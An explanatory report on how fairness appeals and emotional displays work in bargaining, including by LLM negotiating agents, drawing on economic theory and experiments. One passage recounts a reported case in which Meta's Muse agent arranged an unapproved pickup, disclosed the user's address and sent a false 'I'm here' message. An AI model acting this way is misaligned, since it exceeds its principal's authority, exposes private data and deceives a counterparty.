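# Strategic use of fairness and emotional expression in automated negotiation

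## Bargaining and the agents that now do it

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which a computer program takes the place of at least one party. For decades, most of these programs exchanged little more than numbers. Many now run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and bargain in ordinary sentences. They can therefore use tactics that human negotiators have always had, such as calling an offer unfair, pleading a tight budget, or expressing sympathy for the other side's difficult position. These tactics can change the price even when nothing about the goods has changed.

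Here, an agent is a program that negotiates in natural language for a person or organisation, called its principal. The terms come from economics, and *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) applies them to software that searches, communicates and transacts on behalf of human principals.

### What there is to bargain over

Suppose a woman is selling a used bicycle. A repair shop has offered her $40 for it, so she won't sell it for less. A man who wants the bicycle could buy a similar one across town for $80, so he will pay no more than that. These limits are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept, and neither knows the other's.

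Any price between $40 and $80 leaves both the buyer and the seller at least as well off as no sale. That interval is the range of possible agreement, which negotiation researchers often call the "zone of possible agreement", or ZOPA. Its width, $40, is the surplus, the total gain from the sale however the two divide it. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) puts this in symbols. If the buyer's reservation value is b, the seller's is s and the price is p, the buyer gains b − p, the seller gains p − s, and the two gains always add up to b − s. At $60, each gains $20. At $50, the seller gains $10, a quarter of the surplus, and the buyer gains $30.

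This arithmetic doesn't determine a price. The seller would prefer $79 and the buyer $41, but each would be better off accepting the other's preferred price than losing the sale. The outcome depends on what each believes about the other's limit and what each is willing to put up with, and what they say to each other can influence both.

Hidden limits also make deals fail. If the buyer's limit were $30, no price would suit both sides and they would be right to walk away. But a worthwhile sale can also fail if she holds out for $75 and he holds out for $45, each believing the other will give in. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that better tactics would not always prevent this. When both limits are private, no bargaining procedure that people would join voluntarily and that runs without an outside subsidy can in general secure every worthwhile trade.

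So far the only issue has been price, so a dollar more for one side is a dollar less for the other. Most contracts cover several issues, so the total gain is not fixed. Say the seller is moving house on Saturday, and having the bicycle gone by Friday is worth $20 to her, while coming early is a $5 inconvenience for the buyer. She also owns a good lock that is worth $5 to her and $20 to him. If she includes the lock and he comes on Friday, each gives up $5 in value and gets $20 in return. At an unchanged price of $60, each now gains $35 instead of $20, and the surplus grows from $40 to $70. Trading concessions across issues like this is called logrolling. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) distinguish two easily confused measures: value claiming, or how much a negotiator takes for itself, and value creation, or how much the two sides produce jointly. A tactic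 that improves one can worsen the other.

### Talk that binds nobody

An offer commits the person who makes it. If a seller offers a bicycle for $65 and the buyer accepts, they have a deal. Most of what people say while bargaining, such as that another buyer is coming at six or that $50 is all the cash in the house, does not commit them to anything. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define it as talk that does not directly affect payoffs, but say it can still matter. People respond to talk, and their responses affect payoffs.

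How far a listener should believe a claim depends on what the speaker would gain by lying. Farrell and Rabin imagine a company that wants to give a new employee, Sally, a demanding job if her ability is high and an easy one if it is low. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie and the company can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the company learns nothing from the claim. In intermediate cases, she would like to exaggerate only a little, and a vague claim can still be informative even when a precise one cannot.

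Haggling over the bicycle is close to the case where words convey nothing. A buyer who will pay up to $80 and one who will pay only up to $50 would both like the seller to believe that their limit is $50. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) states that in a game where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, no equilibrium (a pattern of play in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone) contains informative messages. But the buyer and seller both lose if the sale falls through, and that shared interest leaves some room for believable signals.

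Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, used millions of eBay negotiations to study sellers who asked for a round sum. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12 percent lower than those for comparable items, but were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell. They interpret the round number as a signal that the seller will cut the price to sell quickly. Buyers can believe the signal because a patient seller would not want to attract low offers.

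The best field evidence on the use of words in bargaining comes from eBay's German site. Until May 2016, buyers and sellers could send each other only numbers. Then eBay let website users, but not mobile app users, attach a message of up to 250 characters to an offer. *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2023) compares the two groups before and after the change. Its sample covers 3.3 million negotiations, 44 percent of which ended in a sale. Among those who used messages, the chance of a sale rose by eight percentage points, or 14 percent fewer breakdowns. The effect took about four weeks to reach full size. Over the same weeks, experienced sellers' wording converged, while the wording of buyers, most of whom bargained only once or twice, stayed close to random. Messages that resembled those of experienced sellers were more likely to succeed.

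This is good evidence that free text changes whether people reach a deal, but much weaker evidence about which text does so. The comparison of wordings is descriptive, and Backus and colleagues conclude only that the pattern fits earlier findings that explaining a price by one's costs works and that gushing can backfire. Farrell and Rabin add that people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than game theory suggests they should. A calculating speaker can exploit listeners who more or less believe what they are told.

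### The ultimatum game

Economists usually model cheap talk as changing what the listener believes. Appeals to fairness may also change what the listener is willing to accept. A laboratory game without any talk provides the simplest demonstration that people care about more than their own money.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a fixed sum. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares, and if the responder rejects the offer, both receive nothing. There is only one round, so rejecting a low offer can't win a better one later. A responder who cares only about money therefore accepts $1 out of $10, or any other positive amount, and a proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount possible. The responder could threaten beforehand to refuse anything under half, and a proposer who believed the threat would offer an equal split. But a purely self-interested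 responder would have no reason to carry out the threat after receiving a lower offer.

*More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that proposers offer 40 to 50 percent of the sum on average, and that an equal split is the most common offer. Responders almost always accept such offers and almost never accept offers well below 20 percent, so a proposer earns most by offering between 40 and 50 percent. A generous offer can therefore come from either fairness or self-interest. Refusals are harder to explain by self-interest, because a responder who rejects $1 gives up $1 to avoid a division he dislikes.

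The bicycle sale turns into an ultimatum if the seller says $78 is her final price and means it. Accepting would leave the buyer $2 better off. If he knows that her limit is $40, he may well refuse, which would cost him $2 and her $38.

### From numerical offers to conversation

The idea of handing such a sale to a program is about as old as web commerce. In the mid-1990s, Chavez and Maes's *Kasbah* described an online marketplace at the MIT Media Lab that began as an attempt to reinvent the classified advertisement. Users created agents to buy and sell goods for them. According to lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, a user could set a desired price, a highest or lowest acceptable price and a deadline. The bicycle seller's reservation value would have been the lowest acceptable price.

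Research in the following years concentrated on how a program should concede. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) traces this work to Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, who in 1998 introduced formulas that compute the next offer from the time left before a deadline and from the other side's behaviour. For a seller who opens at $90 and has ten rounds, a simple rule of this kind would set the asking price in round t at 90 − 50 × (t/10)^k. With k equal to 1, the price falls by $5 a round. With k equal to 3, it is still about $84 at the halfway point, and most of the drop comes near the end. Researchers later tested such strategies against each other in a regular contest, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. Machine learning then replaced some of the hand-written rules. Bergemann and colleagues recount that in 2022 Green and Plunkett used eBay's records to train programs that outdid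 human buyers, largely by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer.

Some programs learned to negotiate in words before large language models. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues trained a system to divide a set of objects through written dialogue. A year later, He and colleagues built one to bargain over second-hand goods, in which one component chose the move and another worded it. The language of both systems was rather stiff. Large language models removed that limit, and *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the result as a shift from numerical bidding to linguistic persuasion. An agent can now give reasons and framing along with its price instead of relying on the number alone.

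A prompt is the written instruction that the model receives before it starts. In the experiments of Bergemann and colleagues, the prompt contained the agent's role, its reservation value, a description of the item and some advice on tactics. A prompt for the bicycle might read "Sell this bicycle for as much as you can, never accept less than $40, and be friendly". To measure the effect of friendliness, a researcher can run the same sale with and without the last three words.

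Private reasoning is text that the model writes before its message, hidden from the other side. The seller's agent might note privately that the buyer has jumped from $45 to $55 and will probably go higher, then tell the buyer that it would love the bicycle to find a good home but cannot go below $70. A transcript records the messages and offers the two sides exchanged, and researchers can often add the private reasoning to it.

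In free conversation, it can be unclear whether an agent that writes "what about $55?" is making an offer, posing a hypothetical or commenting on the market. Bergemann and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by making agents register binding offers through one command and send messages through another. They ran 15,000 negotiations among five 2025-generation models. The most successful model opened far from its limit and conceded gradually, which won it both the largest share of the surplus and the highest rate of deals. Buyers that conceded quickly did worst on both measures. An agent that writes kindly may also concede faster, so researchers who compare tone without accounting for the offers will attribute the effects of those offers to kindness.

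Companies already use such agents. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics, reports that Walmart lets AI negotiate replenishment terms without human approval with suppliers of frequently purchased, low-margin goods. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) names Maersk and Vodafone as other firms that use agents for supplier deals.

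Consumers have negotiating agents too. In September 2026 Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can negotiate for its user. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives selling a car for more and lowering a bill as examples. By the end of November people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times, according to Reuters' *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026), although only 8 percent of US shoppers were using any agent to make purchases.

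One early story closely resembles the bicycle example. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* describes how a user, Matt Robb, had his Muse handle the sale of a used keyboard. According to Robb, whose account rests on his own screenshots, the agent arranged a pickup he had not approved, gave the buyer his address, and then sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" when he was not available. The message took no effort to send, and the buyer could not check it from outside the building.

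Suppose an agent selling the bicycle writes that $70 is only fair, given the new tyres, and that it understands how tight money can be. How do such sentences affect the price and the chance of a sale? Do agents write them because they lead to better deals, or because the models learned from text in which polite people write that way? How could someone reading the transcript tell which?

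## What an appeal to fairness does in a bargain

A fairness appeal is a statement that uses a norm of fairness to justify or reject terms. The bicycle's seller makes one when she writes that $70 is only fair, given the new tyres. The buyer makes one too if he replies that $70 is unfair because a neighbour sold the same model for $55. "Another buyer is coming at six" is also an argument for a high price, but it isn't a fairness appeal because it doesn't rest on what people ought to get.

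An offer can be fair without an appeal to fairness. If the seller asks for $60, she is offering an equal division of the $40 surplus, perhaps without knowing it, since she can't see the buyer's limit. Whether the outcome is fair depends on the final deal, and two hard bargainers who never mention fairness may well end up at $60. A seller can also call a demand for $78 fair. People often use the word without making an argument, as when a buyer accepts a price by writing "sounds fair, see you Friday" and gives no reason for accepting it.

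### One bicycle, several fair prices

People disagree about what is fair partly because they have several norms to choose from. A reasonable person might make any of the arguments below about the same bicycle.

| Norm | What someone might say | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Equality (both gain the same) | "That way we each come out $20 ahead." | $60 |
| Equity (gains follow contributions) | "I put on the new tyres, so I should get what they add." | $70 |
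| Need | "I need it to get to work and I'm short this month." | $50 |
| Precedent | "The same model went for $55 down the street." | $55 |
| Fair procedure | "Let's ask a mechanic and both accept the answer." | Whatever the mechanic decides |

The equity price is $70 if the tyres account for $20 of the $80 that the bicycle is worth to the buyer. The seller gets credit for that $20 and half of the other $20 of surplus, so she gains $30. An appeal to need could favour either side, since the seller may be behind on her rent. An appeal to procedure doesn't specify a price, but someone who can guess the result may propose the procedure for that reason. If the buyer knew that the repair shop had offered only $40, for example, he would be keen to ask the mechanic there.

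Laboratory bargainers switch between these norms when the circumstances change. The equal split is the usual offer in the ultimatum game, where the experimenter provides the money and neither player has done anything to earn it. Güth and Kocher report that when Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles, players paid about twice as much to be the proposer as to be the responder, equal splits nearly disappeared, and responders got roughly a third of the money. In another experiment, giving the proposer role to the players with better quiz scores also weakened equal sharing. A seller who mentions her new tyres is giving the same kind of reason for moving away from an equal split.

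### A complaint as a threat

The most direct way for a fairness appeal to affect a price is by warning that the speaker may refuse. In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a formula for how much inequality a person will put up with. If one person receives x and the other receives y, the first person's satisfaction is

x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

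α measures how much a person dislikes being behind, and β measures how much they dislike being ahead. β is assumed to be at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α, so the person dislikes being behind at least as much as being ahead. Someone for whom both are zero cares only about money.

Now take an ultimatum game over a sum of 1. The proposer offers the responder a share s that is less than half and keeps 1 − s. The responder would be behind by (1 − s) − s, or 1 − 2s, so accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s). Rejecting is worth 0, because both get nothing and nobody is ahead. The responder therefore accepts only if

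s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which rearranges to s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

When α is 0, the responder accepts any offer. The smallest share the responder accepts rises to a fifth when α is 1/3, a third when α is 1, and four ninths when α is 4, but it never reaches half. A responder always accepts half or more, since the only way to remove an advantage would be to reject the offer and destroy all the money.

In the bicycle example, a buyer with an α of 1 who knows the seller's limit wants at least a third of the $40 surplus, or $13.33, so he turns down any final price above $66.67. The seller can't observe α, which gives the buyer a reason to talk about fairness. Suppose she cares only about money and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that his α is 1 and a three-in-four chance that it is 0. A final price just under $80 would gain her nearly $40 three times out of four, or about $30 on average. A price of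 $66 would gain her a certain $26, so she asks for the higher price. If he complains that she is being unfair, and this persuades her that the chance his α is 1 is one in two, the higher price would gain her only about $20 on average. She then does better to ask for $66, almost $14 less than she would have asked without the complaint.

A buyer who cares only about money would save the same $14 by making the same complaint, so by the usual logic of cheap talk, the seller should ignore it. The complaint may still work, because some people really do give up money to avoid an unfair deal and because listeners tend to believe more than they should under the theory.

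The threshold also depends on what the buyer knows. If the seller claims that the repair shop offered her $60, a price of $70 appears to give each of them $10. He may accept it happily, though she is really gaining $30. People take advantage of such gaps in knowledge in the laboratory. In an ultimatum game reported in *Fairness Considerations When I Know More than You Do* (Overgaauw, Güroğlu and Crone, 2012), adults offered an average of 4.9 of ten coins when the responder could see all ten, and 3.4 when the responder could see only five.

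A threat to refuse matters only if the refusal would leave the other side worse off. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment in four countries in which nine players competed to make an offer to a single responder, who could accept or reject the best one. After five or six rounds, the responder was getting essentially everything. In another experiment, several responders competed for one proposer's offer. By the fifth round, 71 percent of them were willing to accept an offer of nothing. These players may have cared about fairness as much as anyone else, but a player who held out for a better split would have lost the deal to a competitor, and the result would have been just as unequal.

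If five buyers are waiting for a bicycle, one buyer's complaint about the price shouldn't worry the seller much. An employee who complains about wages is in a stronger position, because someone who accepts a low wage can still respond by working less hard.

### Splitting the difference

A fairness appeal can also help two people settle on a price when neither is threatening to leave. Suppose a buyer and a seller would both accept any price from $40 to $80 but still have to agree on one. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that bargainers in this position tend to converge on an outcome that stands out, because each can expect the other to expect it. The midpoint is an obvious candidate. Saying "let's meet in the middle" draws attention to it, so the appeal can work even when neither person cares about fairness.

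In economic theory, bargainers can also reach a nearly equal split without caring about fairness or following a suggestion. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes the standard model, in which two people take turns making offers and a dollar gained one round later is worth δ dollars now. Let v be the first mover's share. The other person could refuse and make the next offer, which would be worth δv, so the first offer has to leave at least that much. This gives v = 1 − δv, or v = 1/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.9, the first mover gets about 53 percent. As delay matters less, δ approaches 1 and the share approaches one half. Two selfish and equally patient people who knew each other's limits would therefore agree on a price close to $60, so an equal split is poor evidence that anyone was trying to be fair.

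That model divides the real surplus, but people who offer to split the difference usually mean the gap between the two prices on the table, and each side chose its own price. If the seller asks for $100 and the buyer bids $50, the midpoint is $75. If he bids $20 instead, it is $60. The rule treats both sides identically, but he has saved $15 by opening with a less reasonable bid. Every dollar he takes off his bid lowers the price by 50 cents. The seller can do the same. If she asks for $120 against his $20, the midpoint goes back up to $70.

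A bid of $20, though, is half what the repair shop offered, and the seller may decide that the buyer isn't serious. Suggesting the split can also be a mistake. With the prices at $100 and $50, a seller who proposes $75 has revealed that she would take $75. The buyer can treat that as her new asking price, stay at $50 and suggest splitting the difference again, which brings them to $62.50.

Exaggeration can also prevent a sale that would benefit both sides. Chatterjee and Samuelson showed this in 1983 for a buyer and a seller who each submit one sealed price and trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. If each limit is equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $100, then in the best-known equilibrium a seller with a limit of $40 asks for about $52 and a buyer with a limit of $80 bids about $62, so they trade at about $57. But a buyer with a limit of $60 bids only about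 $48, so he and the same seller miss a sale that would have produced a combined gain of $20. In general, they trade only when the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's.

When a deal covers several issues, splitting each one down the middle can also make people overlook better trades, such as trading the lock for the Friday pickup. This is one cause of perfunctory fairness, an equal split that gives the two sides less in total than another available deal.

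### Giving the other side a reason

Suppose the seller has announced that she won't go below $70 and now regrets it. If she drops to $62 because the buyer keeps pushing, she looks as though she was bluffing, and he may push further. If he shows her that a local shop sells the same model, with a guarantee, for $62, she has a respectable reason to come down and can do so without seeming to give in. Such a reason matters more when a negotiator has to explain the deal to somebody else, as a company's purchasing manager usually does.

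The ultimatum game can't measure how much a face-saving reason helps, because the proposer makes a single offer and has no earlier position to retreat from. The eBay evidence is consistent with reasons being useful, but Backus and colleagues did not distinguish reasons that save face from reasons that change the listener's mind.

An appeal to fairness that does change the listener's mind works by changing what the listener compares the offer with. Fehr and Schmidt note that people judge fairness against a reference outcome, which comes from complicated social comparisons. In the laboratory, they could assume that the reference was an equal split because the subjects arrived as equals and got their roles by chance. Outside the laboratory, people can argue about the reference. *When Do Fair Beliefs Influence Bargaining Behavior* credits Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler with demonstrating in 1986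 that context and framing significantly affect what people consider fair. In one of their survey questions, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. Comparing the new price with the previous day's, 82 percent of respondents called the increase unfair.

The inequity formula gives a rough measure of how much a change of reference can be worth. At $70, the buyer gains $10 and the seller $30. If he thinks they should gain equally and his α is 1, the sale is worth 10 − 20 = −10 to him, and he refuses. If he accepts that the $20 of value from the tyres belongs to her, he compares his $10 with the remaining $10 of her gain, sees no inequality, and buys the bicycle. Her argument has changed his view of what he is entitled to, without giving him new information about his alternatives or her willingness to walk away.

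### Believing one's own appeal

The seller who brought up the tyres may sincerely believe her argument, even though it supports a higher price. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment in which Messick and Sentis told people that one worker had received $25 for seven hours and asked what another should get for ten. Those in the role of the ten-hour worker said $35.24 on average, which is almost the same hourly rate. Those in the seven-hour role said $30.29, about halfway between equal hourly pay and equal total pay. Both are recognisable norms, and people leaned towards the one that favoured them.

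The best-known experiments on this bias in bargaining use a lawsuit. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes the first version, which Loewenstein and colleagues published in 1993. A motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision that no witness had seen. The researchers gave 160 students the same condensed case file and randomly assigned each to one side. Before negotiating, the students predicted what a judge would award and said what settlement a neutral third party would consider fair. The plaintiffs' predictions were $14,527 higher than the defendants', and their fair settlements were $17,709 higher, a gap of more than half the judge's award of $30,560. The further apart a pair's answers were, the longer they took to negotiate and the more likely they were to fail to settle.

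The students had nothing obvious to gain from slanting those answers. They answered the researchers before the bargaining began, and they earned a small bonus if they predicted the judge's award accurately. This suggests that they believed what they said, although the bonus covered only their predictions, since researchers can't pay people for being accurate about fairness.

A correlation between bias and impasse might mean only that stubborn people are both biased and hard to deal with. To rule this out, Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer changed the order of events in a 1995 experiment, whose design Autor describes in detail. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the file. Others read it, predicted the outcome and judged what was fair before they learned which side they were on. Every pair then had 30 minutes to negotiate, made sealed bids every five minutes, and settled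 at the midpoint when the bids overlapped. Each round without a settlement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, and every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money.

Of the pairs who knew their roles before they read the evidence, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of the pairs who learned their roles afterwards. People seem to find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased opinion of it later.

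The size of that effect is less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles first, but the difference was much smaller. In their Bayesian analysis of the new data, it was more likely than not that there was no effect. They still judge the replication a success. In their data, self-serving bias in how people weighed the legal arguments fully accounted for the drop in settlements.

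Other evidence also suggests that the bias makes agreement harder. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that in a simulated labour dispute, the size of the two sides' bias strongly predicted how long their strike lasted. Giving people more background information increased the bias, presumably because they had more to be selective about, while bargaining reduced it. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviewed this research and concluded that the bias causes impasses and comes from evaluating information selectively.

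Kohnz (2006), in *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*, adds self-serving bias to the model of inequity aversion and attributes breakdowns to proposers who are unaware of their own bias. The bicycle's seller, for example, might sincerely believe that anyone would give her credit for the tyres, so she names $70 as a final price and expects the buyer to accept it. He has never thought of the tyres as her contribution, so he walks away, and each thinks the other was greedy.

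Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to help. Babcock and colleagues report that disputants who heard about it expected to see it in their opponents but thought themselves immune. Asking them to write down the weaknesses of their own case worked much better. In an experiment with 98 MBA students, 35 percent of ordinary pairs failed to settle, compared with only 4 percent of pairs who had listed their weaknesses. The average gap between the two sides' predictions of the award fell from $21,783 to $4,676.

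Those figures are for predictions, and judgements of fairness may be harder to change. Stark and Milyavsky gave an updated version of the case to 468 law students, who acted as lawyers for one side. They also changed the question to ask what amount the student would consider fair, regardless of the judge's award. Without a list of weaknesses, the plaintiffs' lawyers put the fair amount $16,351 higher than the defendants' lawyers did. With the list, that gap was still $15,684, even though the $8,172 gap in predictions of the award had disappeared. A lawyer can apparently see that a judge will probably award less and still think the client deserves more, and no ruling on what is fair could prove the lawyer wrong.

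### Objective criteria and who chooses them

The strongest case for basing a negotiation on fairness comes from Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes* (1981), probably the most widely read book on negotiation. They advise negotiators to insist on objective criteria, meaning standards independent of what either side wants, such as market value, precedent, an expert's opinion or what a court would decide. They also recommend fair procedures, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose. They say negotiators should be open to good reasons but refuse to yield to pressure. Haggling over positions favours whoever is more stubborn or opens with a more extreme offer, whereas a buyer who has to justify a very low bid by some standard will struggle to do so.

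*Getting to Yes* gives the example of a negotiation over the law of the sea. India, speaking for developing countries, proposed that companies pay an initial fee of $60 million for each deep-sea mining site, and the United States wanted no initial fee. The delegates learned of an MIT economic model of seabed mining. Its results suggested that a fee that large, due years before any income, would make mining almost impossible, but that companies could afford to pay something. Both sides reconsidered without having to concede to each other. The model helped because nobody had built it to support either position.

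Most disputes offer several respectable criteria of fairness, and people may choose the ones that suit them. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein looked for this in Pennsylvania, where teachers' unions and school boards commonly cite similar districts nearby when they argue about pay. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, the researchers wrote to school board presidents and union heads across the state to ask which districts they considered comparable with their own. Average salaries were about $700 a year higher in the districts the unions listed than in those the boards listed, and places where the lists differed more had more strikes.

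Other districts' pay is public record, but people can disagree about which districts are similar, and self-interest influenced that judgment. The survey can't establish that the lists caused the strikes, and some respondents may have answered strategically, a possibility Autor also raises.

This weakens the advice but doesn't refute it, and Fisher and Ury anticipated some of the difficulty. If two criteria seem equally legitimate, they suggest asking a neutral person to choose, or splitting the difference between the two results. For the bicycle, splitting the difference between the neighbour's $55 and the $70 that includes the tyres gives $62.50. The buyer can still look for the cheapest comparable sale in the county, but he has to find a real one, so he has less freedom than he does in choosing an opening bid. The buyer and seller can also agree on a criterion before they know what price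 it gives, for example by agreeing to accept the average of the last ten local sales before looking them up. Neither can then pick the standard for its result, much as the students who judged the lawsuit before learning their roles had no side to favour.

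## What displays of emotion and empathy do in a bargain

Instead of justifying her price, the bicycle's seller can write that an offer of $50 makes her angry, that she is delighted to hear from the buyer, or that she knows how hard it is to get to work without a bicycle. These statements can change the buyer's next offer even though they don't appeal to a norm of fairness or add a fact about the bicycle. Most of the evidence for such effects comes from experiments on people, and it is more mixed than popular advice about negotiation suggests.

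### Feeling, displaying and understanding

Suppose the buyer comes to see the bicycle and notices packed boxes in the hallway. He might feel sorry for the seller because he remembers his own last move. He might say "moving is awful, you must be exhausted", whether or not he feels anything. He might also work out that she wants the bicycle gone before Saturday, and offer to collect it on Friday if she includes the lock.

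People often call all of this empathy. *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008) uses the word only for an emotional response that connects one person with another. It distinguishes this from perspective-taking, the capacity to consider the world from someone else's viewpoint, which it treats as a matter of thinking. By those definitions, the buyer's sympathy is empathy and his reasoning about Saturday is perspective-taking. His remark about exhaustion is an empathy display. Each can occur without the others, since a swindler can understand a victim very well and feel nothing, and a shy buyer can feel a great deal and talk only about the brakes.

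*The Social Effects of Emotions* (Van Kleef and Côté, 2021) defines an emotional expression as a public display that suggests an emotion, whether or not the person has it. Some theorists think that facial expressions reveal inner states, while others think that tears are a request for support, whatever the person crying feels. Van Kleef and Côté argue that this dispute matters little for the study of how other people react, since they tend to console someone in tears either way. Researchers can likewise study how people respond to displays of anger or sympathy in an agent's messages without first deciding whether the agent feels anything.

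Warmth is broader than any of these displays. It includes greetings, thanks, jokes and exclamation marks, and a seller can be warm without knowing or caring what the buyer needs. Chris Voss, a former FBI hostage negotiator, popularised the narrower idea of tactical empathy in *Never Split the Difference* (2016), written with Tahl Raz. He advises negotiators to work out what the other side feels and why, then put it into words to gain influence. For example, the buyer might say "it sounds like you're worried about getting everything out by Saturday", then wait for the seller to go on talking. This combines perspective-taking with an empathy display. The buyer can do it without feeling sorry for the seller, agreeing with her or offering more money. Voss supports the method mainly with stories from kidnappings and business deals, which can't show how the same negotiations would have gone without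 it.

### Two ways a display can change an offer

The most widely used theory of these effects is the emotions-as-social-information (EASI) model, which the psychologist Gerben van Kleef proposed in *How emotions regulate social life* (2009). In this model, an observer notices a display and recognises the emotion. The display can then change the observer's behaviour through one or both of two routes.

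One way emotion affects a bargain is through what the other side infers from it. People get angry when something blocks their goals and they blame somebody else for it, so an observer can infer the cause from the anger. If the seller is angry about $50, the buyer may conclude that $50 is close to her limit or below it. If she is happy with $50, he may conclude that she would have taken less. Van Kleef and Côté report that people read sadness as a sign of a blocked goal without the blame, and regret as a sign that the person blames themselves.

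The other route is through the observer's own feelings. He may catch the other party's emotion, so that her anger makes him angry. He may have a different feeling that fits hers, such as fear in response to anger or sympathy in response to distress. He may also come to like her more or less.

The two routes can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a buyer values a bicycle at $80. He has bid $50 and is considering raising his bid to $60, which he is sure the seller would accept. Raising it would gain him a certain $20. If he thinks there is an 80 percent chance that she will take $50, staying there is worth $24 on average, so he stays. Her angry reply lowers his estimate to 60 percent. Staying is now worth only $18, so he raises his bid. But if her reply also annoys him so much that buying from her is worth $10 less to him, raising the bid gains him only $10, while staying is worth 60 percent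 of $20, or $12. He therefore stays at $50, even though her anger changed his estimate of her limit as she intended.

According to the model, inference matters more when observers have the time and motivation to think about what the display means, and when they consider it appropriate. A buyer who is in a hurry, or who finds an outburst uncalled for, is more likely to act on his feelings. The model may be too flexible, because it can explain either reaction after the fact. Its better tests measure what observers infer and feel as well as what they offer.

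### Anger that people took for real

The best-known tests of this kind are three experiments by Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead, described in *Emotion in social conflict* (van Kleef, 2004). In one, 128 students at the University of Amsterdam each sold a consignment of mobile phones to a buyer they believed was another student. The buyer was a computer program that made everyone the same series of offers. Buyer and seller bargained over price, warranty and service contract, and the best possible deal was worth 760 points to the seller.

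After the first, third and fifth rounds, the student saw a note stating the buyer's next offer. In one version the first note also said "this offer makes me really angry", and in another it said "I am happy with this offer". In a third version the notes gave only the offer. Over six rounds, students who read the angry notes lowered their demands by 210 points, compared with 173 for those who read no emotion and 122 for those who read the happy notes. Students conceded more to the angry buyer even though its notes made them angrier and gave them a worse impression of it, so those feelings did not govern their bargaining.

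Another experiment, with 103 students, tested whether people concede more to an angry buyer because of what they infer about its limit. The buyer conceded either slowly or quickly, and students estimated its limit on a scale from 1 to 15, where a higher number meant a tougher buyer. When the buyer conceded slowly, students facing an angry buyer put its limit at 9.0 and gave up 240 points, while those facing a happy buyer put it at 7.2 and gave up 73. When the buyer conceded quickly, its emotion made no reliable difference to the estimates or the concessions. Students seem to have used the buyer's anger to judge how far it would go when they were unsure from its offers. Their estimates accounted for only part of the effect on concessions.

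These results support anger as a tactic less strongly than they first appear to. To make the emotions seem genuine, the experimenters had told the students that the buyer didn't know anyone would see the notes, whereas a negotiator who uses anger as a tactic expresses it openly. For an agent, the closest equivalent to the notes would be a leak of its private reasoning.

The remaining experiment, with 77 students, varied both the buyer's supposedly secret notes and the messages it knowingly sent, making each either angry or happy. When the messages were happy, students demanded 465 points on average if the notes were angry and 541 if the notes were happy. When the messages were angry, the notes made no meaningful difference: students demanded 532 points if the notes were angry and 522 if the notes were happy. Students therefore demanded least from a buyer that sent happy messages but wrote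 angry notes. Averaged over the two kinds of note, demands were no lower after angry messages than after happy ones.

Van Kleef suggests that the angry messages frightened students and distracted them from the notes. Students who received angry messages did report more fear. He also considers that students may have dismissed the open anger of a privately happy buyer as a ploy. That would explain why such a buyer gained little, but not why students gave less to a buyer who was angry both in private and in public than to one who was angry but hid it.

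### The average effect of anger, and its costs

Many researchers have since repeated and extended this work. Wang, He and colleagues (2022), in *The advantages and disadvantages of interpersonal anger*, combined 185 results from 67 papers, covering 15,462 people in negotiations and other settings. They measured effects in standard deviations so that they could compare experiments with different scoring systems. People conceded 0.31 standard deviations more to an angry counterpart than to a neutral one, or 0.26 after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished because they found little. With the same correction, people conceded 0.41 standard deviations more to an angry counterpart than to a happy one.

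An effect of 0.26 is small. If concessions follow a bell curve, someone facing an angry counterpart would concede more than someone facing a neutral one about 57 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect. Attitudes towards the angry person worsened by much more, about one standard deviation. People facing an angry counterpart also thought the situation less fair and wanted revenge more.

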